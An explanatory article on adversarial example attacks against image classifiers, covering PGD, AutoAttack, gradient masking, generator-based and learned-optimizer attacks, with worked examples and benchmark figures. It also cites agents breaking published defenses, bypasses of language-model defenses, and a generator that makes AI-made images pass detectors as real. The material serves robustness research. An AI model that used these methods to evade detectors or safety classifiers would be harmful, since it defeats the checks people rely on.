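# Learned attacks: training neural networks to generate adversarial examples

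## How attacks on classifiers work, and which parts can be learned

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied case is image classification. A neural network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after every pixel changes by an amount too small for a person to notice. Procedures for finding such inputs are called attacks. They show what a hostile party could do to a model, and researchers also use them to measure how well a defended model resists attack. Most attacks follow rules designed by people, but in a learned attack, a neural network trained on many earlier attack problems performs part of the procedure.

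### The attack problem

A classifier f takes an image x, which is a list of numbers, and returns one score per class. These scores are called logits, and the class with the highest one is the prediction. The attacker knows the true label y and wants a nearby image x′ that gets a different prediction. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, write the problem in its usual form:

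max L(f(x′), y)  subject to  ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label. The common choice is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes used in much of this research, the standard budget is 8/255, so each value may move by at most 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The attacker wants a wrong label, but a label is either right or wrong, which gives no gradient to follow, so the attack increases the loss instead.

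The standard way to climb is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the default attack. It starts at a random point inside the budget and repeats

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π( x′ₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(x′ₜ), y)) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which each pixel must change to raise the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, moves every pixel by the step size α in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

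Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.40), and a classifier computes s = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 0.8, then outputs "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The true label is cat, and the classifier is correct because s = 0.4. Let the budget be ε = 0.05 and the step size be α = 0.04, and suppose the random start is (0.48, 0.43), where s = 0.14. With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its gradient at this point is (−1.86, 2.79). The signs are (−1, +1), so PGD steps to (0.44, 0.47). The budget limits the first pixel to between 0.45 and 0.55 and the second to between 0.35 and 0.45, so PGD projects the result to (0.45, 0.45). The classifier now outputs "dog" because s = −0.1.

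This toy classifier is linear, so its gradient has the same signs everywhere. The worst point is therefore one corner of the budget, and no rule could improve on PGD's answer. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the sign of the local gradient may not be the best direction over many steps. If a trained rule can improve on PGD, it would be in such networks.

PGD needs the gradient, so it needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, or build adversarial examples on a surrogate model and hope they also fool the target. Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps of PGD against a defended CIFAR-10 network and reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When they built the examples on an independently trained copy instead, the network's accuracy was 64.2%. When the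 surrogate was a version of the network trained without any defense, accuracy was 86.0%, just below the 87.3% the defended network scored with no attack.

That network owed its resistance to adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues posed as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack on one image. The outer minimization adjusts the classifier's weights θ to make the average loss under attack small. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, so every training step attacks the current network and then trains it on the resulting adversarial examples. A better attack, or one that needs less compute, would therefore be useful for building defenses as well as testing them.

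### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is strictly defined as the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing it exactly is generally intractable, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because another attack might have found one.

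In the two-pixel example, an attacker who chose α = 0.01 and stopped after one step would reach (0.47, 0.44), where s = 0.04 and the answer is still "cat". The evaluation would record the input as robust, although a misclassified point lies within the budget. Real networks also appear more robust under weaker attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a model kept 51.31% accuracy under fifty steps of PGD but 42.43% under a stronger set of attacks.

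Certification methods prove that no perturbation within the budget can change certain predictions, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. This bound is usually far too low to show how much attacks miss, but it is close to the attack results for one model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, cite a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% for this model, and their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Any other attack within the budget could therefore fool the model on at most another 0.64% of the test set. For most CIFAR-10 models, nobody has bounds this close, so how much the known attacks miss is still unknown.

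### Broken defenses and the standard test

Weak attacks matter mainly because they overstate the robustness of some defenses far more than others. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which the defense makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose we multiply s in the toy classifier by 1,000. Every decision stays the same, but s at the starting point is now 140, the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1 in computer arithmetic, and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD does not move and the classifier looks perfectly robust.

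Croce and Hein found that in a published CIFAR-10 defense, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss had vanished in almost every pixel. As a result, an improved PGD attack on that loss lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. Other attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masking, through operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, or very deep computations in which the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues wrote attacks suited to each cause and broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

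An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. After 2018, nearly every new defense came with an evaluation that its inventors called adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen such defenses from leading conferences, using only techniques already in the literature. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

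That conclusion is now dated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective, and built *AutoAdvExBench*, a test in which language models must read a defense's paper and code and then break it. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best ensemble of agents, using models from mid-2025, broke 37% of real research implementations and 87% of simplified, exercise-style ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attack algorithms against language models that outperform more than thirty existing methods. Defenses for language models have fared no better than those for images. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve language-model defenses, most with success rates above 90%.

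Adaptive attacks take expert time, and their results depend on who runs them. Croce and Hein combined four fixed attacks into AutoAttack, a test meant to need no tuning. The first is a version of PGD that starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls. The second runs the same procedure on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which does not change when a defense rescales its logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and evaluates them using the model's scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

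The variety of attacks in AutoAttack matters more than the strength of any one of them. On one defended model, the cross-entropy version of PGD left 89.48% accuracy, while the version with the other loss left 0%. On another model, designed to destroy gradient information, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while FAB found no adversarial examples. Across 49 deterministic models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation for all but one, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower.

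Croce and colleagues then adopted AutoAttack for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. They excluded classifiers with zero gradients, randomness, or an internal optimization loop, arguing that no standardized attack handles these reliably. AutoAttack is still the accepted protocol. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the most robust with 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Stronger fixed attacks have added little on models that meet the leaderboard's criteria. A further attack lowered the accuracy of the leading 2021 entry only from 66.58% under AutoAttack to 66.56%. Learned attacks therefore have very little visible room to improve on AutoAttack for these models, and far more for the kinds of defense that RobustBench excludes.

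### Learning to optimize

PGD, its automatic step sizes and its rivals are all optimization procedures that people wrote by hand. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, asked whether a network could learn such a procedure. Ordinary gradient descent lowers a function F by moving its parameters θ a fixed multiple of the gradient. They replaced that rule with the output of a second network, the learned optimizer, with parameters φ of its own:

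θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ,  where  [gₜ, hₜ₊₁] = m_φ(∇F(θₜ), hₜ)

The network m_φ takes the current gradient and a memory h of earlier steps, and returns the next step and an updated memory. To train it, Andrychowicz and colleagues drew many functions F from some family, ran the optimizer on each, summed the values of F along the way, and adjusted φ to make that sum small. Training over many problems rather than many data points is called meta-training. A network that handled all of θ at once would be enormous, so they applied one small network, with two layers of 20 hidden units, to each coordinate separately and kept a separate memory for each.

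The learned optimizer beat standard hand-designed ones on the family of problems it had trained on, but its results outside that family were uneven. After learning to train a small digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 units, it also did well with a layer of 40 units and with two layers. It stopped working properly when the classifier's activation function changed from a sigmoid to a ReLU, a different simple nonlinearity. That change doesn't look drastic, and it would be hard to predict which of these differences would make the optimizer fail.

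The idea applies almost directly to attacks. The altered image x′ replaces θ, the attack loss with its sign reversed replaces F, and each pair of an image and a defended model is one problem in the training family. In *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) distinguish an optimizer's ability to reduce the loss on new problems from the ability of the models it trains to predict new data. Only the first ability matters in a white-box attack, because an adversarial example only needs to fool one classifier on one image.

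### Where a trained network can enter an attack

A network can produce the whole perturbation. Such a generator takes the clean image and returns a perturbation, or the finished adversarial example, in one pass:

x′ = x + G_φ(x),  with  ‖G_φ(x)‖∞ ≤ ε

The generator learns from the gradients of one or more classifiers, but during an attack it receives only the image. The attack is therefore fast and needs no access to the target. However, the generator can use only what it learned about defenses during training, and it cannot correct a perturbation that fails.

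A learned optimizer instead keeps the loop of PGD and replaces the sign of the gradient. In Yang, Dong and colleagues' version,

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π( x′ₜ + α · gₜ ),  where  [gₜ, hₜ₊₁] = m_φ(∇L(f(x′ₜ), y), hₜ)

A network trained as the update rule takes the gradient at the current image and its memory of earlier gradients, and returns the direction of the next step. It requires white-box access, which gives it new information about the target at every step. Croce and Hein's experiments suggest that better steps alone might help less than a better loss. Across 43 defended models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under a well-chosen version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Their automatic step sizes lowered it to 54.00% with the same loss, while keeping that PGD and changing only the loss lowered it to 50.47%. Tramèr and colleagues point out that some evaluations used a loss that was a poor proxy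 for misclassification, so even a perfect optimizer could have failed. A trained update rule has the same problem unless the loss is also fixed.

With black-box access, an attacker has no gradient to give a network as input, but a network can still guide the search. A random-search attack draws a candidate change from some distribution, queries the model, and keeps the candidate if the loss rises. People normally choose that distribution by hand, for instance how large a patch to alter and how quickly to shrink it during the search. In a learned search, a network takes a summary of the queries so far, such as how often recent candidates succeeded, and sets the distribution's parameters for the next draw. The attack still draws candidates at random and keeps them only if the loss rises, so a badly trained network may waste queries but cannot make the attack accept a change that lowers the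 loss.

### Two questions for any learned attack

Suppose an attacker trains a learned attack on a set of defended models, freezes its parameters φ, and then attacks a defended model f that was not in the set. Is the robust accuracy of f under the learned attack at least as low as under a fixed attack that uses the same number of gradient computations or queries? The answer will depend on how f differs from the training models. It may differ in little more than its random starting weights, or its defense may work on a different principle.

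A learned attack can also be tested on the individual test images that f still classifies correctly after strong fixed attacks, including at least AutoAttack. If it finds a misclassified version of any of these images within the same ε, the fixed attacks missed that failure. A learned attack that beats PGD on average may not find any such images, because AutoAttack may already have found the same errors. It may also find some even when robust accuracy is higher under it than under the fixed attacks, because two attacks can succeed on different images.

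A fixed attack can find more failures by running longer, so a learned attack's advantage can be attributed to its training only if both attacks had the same amount of computation. In the one case out of 49 where AutoAttack did not improve on the published figure, the original evaluation had reached 52.81%, against AutoAttack's 52.84%, using a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

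## Networks that output the whole perturbation in one pass

PGD starts afresh on every image, whereas a generator does nearly all of its work in advance, during training.

### How a generator learns

The attacker picks a classifier f with accessible gradients, freezes its weights and collects training images. At each training step, the generator G_φ takes an image x and returns an array of the same size. A budget step P brings this array within ε, the attacker adds it to x, and f gives a loss on the result. Backpropagation carries the gradient of that loss back through f, through P and into the generator's weights:

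φ ← φ + η · ∇_φ L( f(x + P(G_φ(x))), y )

Here η is the learning rate. PGD backpropagates the gradient only as far as the pixels and uses it to update only the image under attack. When training a generator, the gradient continues back to the network's weights, which are used for every image, so training on one image also changes the perturbations for the others.

The budget step can either clip the raw output or scale it. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the raw output for a two-pixel image is (0.10, −0.02). Clipping gives (0.05, −0.02), while scaling halves both values and gives (0.05, −0.01). Clipping uses more of the budget, but a clipped pixel passes no gradient back, because a slightly different raw value would give the same result. A generator that overshoots on many pixels early in training may therefore stop learning from them. A common compromise is to pass each value through the tanh function,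 which maps it to between −1 and 1, and then multiply by ε.

For the two-pixel cat-and-dog classifier described earlier, the best change to any cat image is (−0.05, +0.05), and the best change to any dog image is the reverse. A generator would only have to learn to tell cats from dogs. In a deep network, the best change depends on the image in far more complicated ways, and the generator has to compress that dependence into its weights. (Generators that attack language models have a different problem, since they must output text.)

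### From output losses to feature losses

Baluja and Fischer introduced the idea in *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017). Their network minimizes

β‖x′ − x‖² + ‖f(x′) − r(f(x), t)‖²

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. In the second, r takes the classifier's probabilities for the clean image, raises the probability of a chosen wrong class t above the rest, and rescales them all. The network therefore learns to rank t first while keeping the other classes in their original order. Each target class needs its own network. A larger β penalizes changes more heavily but does not cap them, so the attacker has to tune β and then check how large the perturbations are.

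In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues set a hard limit on the perturbation's size and scaled the network's output to fit it. They trained the network either to raise the cross-entropy for the true class or to lower it for a chosen wrong class. They also tried feeding the network a fixed random pattern instead of the image, which produces a single universal perturbation that the attacker adds to every image.

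AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues published in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018), adds a discriminator D. This second network trains alongside the generator and learns to tell altered images from clean ones. The generator minimizes

L_adv + α · E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] + β · E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

L_adv falls as the classifier f makes the mistake the attacker wants. The middle term falls when the discriminator D classifies an altered image as clean, which pushes the generator toward natural-looking changes. The last term penalizes only perturbations larger than c. The discriminator helps with appearance, but it gives the generator no information about how to fool f or any other classifier.

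Later objectives aim more directly at transfer, meaning success on models other than the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues, in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), used a relativistic loss, which applies the cross-entropy to the change in the logits, f(x′) − f(x). Suppose a clean image has logits of 5 for the true class and 1 for the only other class, and a perturbation changes them to 4.5 and 1.5. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the true class has a probability of 0.95, so the gradient on its logit is only about 0.05. The relativistic loss uses the changes, −0.5 and +0.5, which give a probability of 0.27 and a gradient of 0.73, so images that f classifies confidently still contribute to training. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, call this attack CDTP and note that its generator can train on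 paintings or cartoons and then attack photographs.

LTP, from Nakka and Salzmann's *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), ignores the classifier's output. If f_ℓ(x) denotes the activations in an intermediate layer ℓ, the generator maximizes

‖f_ℓ(x′) − f_ℓ(x)‖²

Training a generator to attack a surrogate's intermediate features needs no labels. The rationale is that different networks have more in common in these features than in the final layers that turn them into a decision. According to *AIM* (Li, Ma and Jiang, 2025), most later generators have also tried to reduce overfitting to the surrogate and to the training images. The generator in *AIM* takes a second image as input and uses its content to push the first toward a chosen class.

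### The amortization gap

Spreading the cost of an attack over many images in this way is known as amortization, and it has a price. For every image, the loss that the generator reaches is at most the largest loss available within the budget, so the same holds for the averages:

E[ L(f(x + G_φ(x)), y) ] ≤ E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The difference between the two sides is the amortization gap. The gap may be large because the generator is too small, its training stopped early, or the new images differ from the training images.

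The right-hand side uses the true maxima, which PGD may also fail to reach. Suppose the largest possible losses on two images are 3.0 and 1.0, and a generator reaches 2.4 and 0.8 while PGD reaches 2.2 and 1.0. Both average 1.6 against a possible 2.0, but the generator does better on the first image and PGD on the second. A generator can therefore find errors that PGD misses, even though it never computes a gradient on the image it is attacking.

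The generator has a second disadvantage when the target is a model other than f. Suppose the target is another two-pixel classifier, s = 4x₁ + 6x₂ − 4, which also gives the image (0.50, 0.40) a score of s = 0.4 and classifies it as "cat". The generator would still output the change that fools the first classifier, (−0.05, +0.05), which raises s to 0.5 and makes the second classifier more confident. PGD would use the second classifier's gradient and step to (0.45, 0.35), where s = −0.1.

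### When training pays for itself

Suppose that training a generator takes as much compute as 1,000,000 passes through the classifier, that PGD needs 100 passes per image, and that the generator needs one. Attacking N images then takes 1,000,000 + N passes with the generator, including training, and 100N with PGD, so the generator saves compute only after about 10,100 images. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an evaluator who attacks one model once would use slightly less compute with PGD. If PGD needed only 20 passes per image, the break-even point would rise to about 52,600 images. Adversarial training attacks far more images than that, but the classifier keeps changing, so the generator has to keep training too.

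*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) measured how many images a generator must attack before its total time, including training, falls below that of an iterative attack. Its generator, Tricker, alters AI-made images so that a detector classifies them as real photographs. Training took less than two and a half hours on average, and each attack took about 13 milliseconds. MIG, a fixed iterative attack designed for transfer, took between 0.37 and 15.78 seconds per image, depending on how long the detector's gradients took to compute. Tricker's total time fell below MIG's after 7,956 images on the detector with the fastest gradients and after 608 on the one with the slowest. Against MuMoDIG, a later version of MIG, the range was 1,730 to 5,954 images.

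These calculations assume that the two attacks work equally well and that the target stays the same. An attacker who trains a new generator for each new defense has to repeat the full training each time, so whether generators save computation depends heavily on whether they transfer to new targets.

### Attacks on models outside the training

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests how well more than a hundred attacks transfer between models under common settings. It uses 1,000 images in the style of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The default surrogate is ResNet-50, an undefended convolutional network. The targets are five defenses, four convolutional networks including the surrogate, and four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. An attack's success rate is the share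 of its altered images that the target misclassifies.

LTP has success rates between 98.4% and 99.8% on undefended convolutional networks. I-FGSM, essentially PGD without the random start, fools the surrogate just as often as LTP, on 99.6% of images, but it fools VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5%. TAP, a fixed attack that, like LTP, maximizes differences between features, fools VGG-16 on over 93%. Most of LTP's advantage over I-FGSM on VGG-16 therefore probably comes from its loss, and a smaller part from the trained network.

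A single pass can achieve about the same average success rate as optimizing each image separately. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) compresses each image to a short code with a pretrained autoencoder, then optimizes that code for 150 steps, averaging the gradient over four randomly resized and cropped copies at each step. On the eight undefended networks that appear in both works, this attack averages an 89.1% success rate with a ResNet-50 surrogate, and LTP, which needs only one pass, averages 89.0%. The comparison is rough because the image sets differ and the latent attack penalizes changes beyond the budget but doesn't strictly prevent them. LTP did better on the convolutional networks, while the latent attack did better on ViT, the original vision transformer, with 71.3% against 53.5%.

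The attacks' success rates differ much more against defenses. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results in percent. HGD and NRP are networks that clean an image before classification, DiffPure does the same with a diffusion model, and randomized smoothing combines the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the image.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained | HGD | Randomized smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
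|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (fixed) | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| ADA (generator) | 89.4 | 18.1 | 38.4 | 1.4 | 27.9 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| LTP (generator) | 99.8 | 53.5 | 41.1 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| GE-AdvGAN (generator) | 90.1 | 18.1 | 41.2 | 73.5 | 36.0 | 59.8 | 45.3 |
| CDTP (generator) | 99.2 | 38.3 | 42.1 | 94.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 32.5 |
| DSVA (generator) | 90.3 | 56.3 | 42.5 | 72.7 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 46.9 |
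| OPS (fixed) | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| DRA (fixed, fine-tuned surrogate) | 96.8 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 75.3 |

Wang and colleagues also classify DiffAttack and FAP as generator attacks, but both appear to optimize each image separately. All seven attacks in the category, including these two, score between 38.4% and 45.7% on the adversarially trained model. The denoiser HGD barely reduces LTP's success but blocks ADA almost completely. The generator's objective evidently makes a large difference against some defenses but very little against adversarial training.

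### How much the attack adds to ordinary error

Even the 41.1% success rate overstates LTP's effect on the adversarially trained model, because it includes images that the model would have misclassified anyway. Wang and colleagues do not report the model's error on clean images, which matters because adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet substantially.

Similar models give a rough estimate of the clean error. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Akrm and Gomaa, 2025) reports 60.59% clean accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, reports 64.02% for another, so their errors are 39.4% and 36.0%. The lowest scores in Wang and colleagues' own results are close to these, at 39.7% for I-FGSM and 38.4% for ADA. If their model has a similar clean error, LTP added about two to five percentage points. The estimate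 could be off because the benchmark's 1,000 images may be easier or harder than the full ImageNet validation set. Reporting the model's error on unperturbed images would settle the matter, and *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) plots this error beside its transfer results.

Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, largely avoid this problem because an ordinary mistake will rarely land on that label. M3D, the best of three targeted generators in the benchmark, succeeds on 89.2% of images against VGG-16 and 0.2% against the adversarially trained model. AIM succeeds on 51.6% and 0.1%. Nearly all the fixed targeted attacks do just as badly on the adversarially trained model. The exception is OPS at 45.2%, but this is oddly more than twice its 19.7% on undefended VGG-16, so the figure may include ordinary errors of the kind seen with I-FGSM.

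Adversarial examples for the model certainly exist. For adversarial training, Wang and colleagues cite *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which saved time by training on one-step attacks. That paper's main ImageNet classifier kept 43% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 2/255, an eighth of the benchmark's. In *Defense That Attacks*, twenty steps of white-box PGD at 5/255 reduce the adversarially trained ResNet-50 to 8.15% accuracy. So at 16/255 almost every image should have a misclassified version, but the generators fail to produce one for most images.

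### The surrogate's share of the failure

DRA reaches 70.8% on the adversarially trained model, which is 31 to 35 points above the estimated clean error. It uses a fixed iterative update rule but first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients line up with the directions in which an image becomes more or less typical of its class. The learning therefore goes into the surrogate rather than into a network that outputs perturbations. OPS reaches 60.9% without fine-tuning the surrogate, by combining gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image.

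Both attacks compute many gradients per image and LTP computes none, so the comparison does not hold computation equal. More computation per image would not help LTP, however, because a trained generator always gives the same output for the same image. Wang and colleagues also caution against comparing attacks across categories, because an attacker could combine attacks from different categories. Training a generator on DRA's surrogate would show how much of the difference comes from the surrogate and how much from the single pass, but the benchmark does not include such combinations.

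There is some reason to blame the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues' PGD examples also did far more damage to a defended network when the surrogate was defended too. *CAAD 2018* (2018), an account of entries to an attack-and-defense competition, reports an adversarial transformation network that fooled every evaluation model but one, a defense named "Dropout", on nearly 100% of images. The fooled models included the top defenses from an earlier contest. It was a good attack, but its surrogates included the strongest adversarially trained model then public, and many of the defenses were built around that same model, so they were only partly new to the generator.

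### New images and new detectors

Awad and colleagues separate two kinds of novelty that are easy to confuse: new sources of images and new target models. They used four detectors of synthetic images, named D³, GramNet, RINE and SPAI, and pictures from five image-making models. For every pairing of a detector with an image-making model, they trained Tricker on 4,000 images and tested it on 2,000 others. Its loss is

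−2 log p(real | x′) + 5 · RMSE(x, x′)

where p is the detector's probability that the image is real and RMSE is the root-mean-square change to the pixels. There is no hard budget.

Before the attack, the detectors flagged an average of 90.36% of synthetic images (their recall). Tricker reduced average recall to 0.71% when the target was the detector it had trained on. MIG reduced it to 1.56%, MuMoDIG to 0.35% and PGD to 2.9%, all with a budget of 16/255. The amortization gap apparently makes little difference when the target is the detector used in training.

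PGD failed only on RINE, whose average recall under PGD must have been about 12% to give the overall figure of 2.9%. RINE's recall under Tricker was at most about 3%. Tricker therefore fooled RINE on some images where PGD failed, but this does not show that PGD overlooked perturbations within its budget that would have fooled RINE. Tricker changed pixels less than MIG on average, but it could change individual pixels by more than 16/255, and its worst images contain visible rings and over-bright patches.

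Awad and colleagues tested whether the attack worked on new image sources by holding out one image-making model at a time. They kept the detector fixed, attacked the held-out model's images with the Tricker networks trained on the other four, and averaged the results. Recall still fell sharply in most cases. The weakest transfer they single out was to images from BigGAN, an older image-making model, on which D³ kept 42.58% recall. Tricker had evidently learned weaknesses of the detector that depended little on the image source.

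Changing the detector weakened Tricker much more. On detectors it was not trained on, average recall was 67.96% under Tricker, compared with 45.8% under MIG and 51.1% under MuMoDIG, so both fixed attacks transferred better. Results varied widely between pairs of detectors. When the source of the images also changed, a Tricker trained on RINE reduced GramNet's recall to 6.20%, but one trained on GramNet left RINE's recall at 96.36%, slightly higher than with no attack.

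Ordinary image processing can make an attack appear to transfer better than it does. Under a transferred Tricker attack, the detectors' recall fell from 67.96% to 54.78% when the images were JPEG-compressed. But compression alone reduced recall to 55.07%, so Tricker lowered it by only about 0.3 points more. With the same compression, the MIG attack reduced recall to 46.37%.

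## Networks that choose each step of an iterative attack

Unlike a generator, a learned optimizer receives a new gradient from the target at every step, so it can correct a step that went wrong.

### The update rule for one pixel

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, used a very small recurrent network, which is a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Let ∇ₜ be the gradient of the loss for a single pixel value at step t, and let hₜ be the memory, a list of ten numbers that starts at zero. The direction gₜ and the new memory are

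gₜ = tanh(V hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = tanh(U ∇ₜ + W hₜ)

and the attack then moves the pixel and projects it back to the budget:

x′ₜ₊₁ = Π( x′ₜ + gₜ )

U has 10 weights, which turn the gradient into ten numbers. W has 10 × 10 = 100, which mix the ten numbers of the old memory, and V has 10, which reduce the memory to one number. The total is 120 weights.

The attack uses the same 120 weights for every color value of every pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so the attack runs 3,072 copies of the network in parallel. Each copy has its own memory, so pixels with different gradient histories can change differently. The network gets information about the image and neighboring pixels only through the gradient. Because each copy handles a single value, the attack works on images of any size.

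Xiong and Hsieh's printed equations compute the direction from the memory before the current gradient updates it. Since the memory starts at zero, the first step would always be zero, and every later step would leave out the current gradient. Recurrent networks usually compute the output from the updated memory, gₜ = tanh(V hₜ₊₁), as does the following example.

Suppose the memory holds one number instead of ten, with U = 2, W = 0.5 and V = 1, and the pixel's first two gradients are 0.5 and −0.1. At the first step, the memory becomes tanh(2 × 0.5) = 0.76, and the direction is tanh(0.76) = 0.64. At the second, the memory becomes tanh(2 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.76) = 0.18, and the direction is tanh(0.18), which also rounds to 0.18. PGD's sign rule would give directions of +1 and then −1. With a step size of 2/255, PGD would move the pixel up by 2/255 and then back down by the same amount, while the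 learned rule would move it up by 1.28/255 and then by another 0.35/255.

Whether PGD or the learned rule does better depends on why the gradient changed sign. If the change was a brief effect of other pixels moving, PGD has wasted two steps. If the gradient stays at −0.1, the learned rule turns around one step late, with a third direction of −0.11. Training has to find weights that balance these two cases well on average.

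A standard recurrent network also adds a constant, called a bias, inside each tanh. Xiong and Hsieh removed both biases so that the image would stop changing near a maximum of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero. An output bias of 0.1 would still move every pixel by about 0.1 per step there, more than three times the total change of 0.031 allowed on CIFAR-10. Without biases, the step is zero when the gradients are zero and the memory is empty.

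The size of the gradient also affects the learned rule, but not PGD. If the first gradient in the example were 0.005 instead of 0.5, PGD would still take a full step, but the learned direction would be only 0.01. So a rule trained on one classifier may take steps that are too small on another with much smaller gradients, unless the attacker rescales the gradients first.

### Training through the steps

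Training follows Andrychowicz and colleagues, except that the attacker adjusts the weights φ to raise the summed loss over an attack's T steps instead of lowering it:

J(φ) = E[ Σₜ₌₁ᵀ wₜ · L(f(x′ₜ), y) ]

The average runs over images, and over defended models if there are several. The weights wₜ set how much the loss at each step counts. Although an attacker only uses the final image, Xiong and Hsieh got better results when they counted the earlier losses as well as the last, with wₜ = t and T = 10. Yang and colleagues weighted all 20 steps equally.

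Counting the earlier steps in the objective rewards speed, sometimes at the expense of the final result. For example, one rule might reach losses of 1, 2 and 3 over three steps, while another reaches 0.5, 1 and 3.5. The second ends higher, but the first scores 6 against 5 with equal weights, and 14 against 13 with weights of 1, 2 and 3. The second scores higher only if the last step counts for much more than the others. Weights of 1, 1 and 4, for instance, give it 15.5 against 15.

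The weights φ affect the tenth loss through all ten steps, because each step changes the image and the memory that the next one starts from. Training therefore backpropagates through ten copies of the network joined end to end, which is called unrolling the attack. The gradients that enter the network also depend on φ, because φ affects the images at which the attacker computes them. Accounting for this dependence would require second derivatives of the classifier. Andrychowicz and colleagues ignored the dependence in their original learned optimizer.

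Unrolling becomes harder as the attack gets longer. The computer has to store every step, and the training gradient is a product with one factor per step. If each factor were 1.5, the product would be about 58 after ten steps and about 4 × 10¹⁷ after a hundred. Xiong and Hsieh report no trouble of this kind with ten steps. Yang and colleagues used truncated backpropagation, which carries the gradient back through only a limited number of steps.

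Truncation tends to make the network favor steps that help quickly, because the training loss excludes any benefit that comes after the cutoff. This is known as short-horizon bias. It is a serious problem for optimizers that have to train a classifier over thousands of steps, but it should matter less for an attack on one image, which takes perhaps twenty or a hundred.

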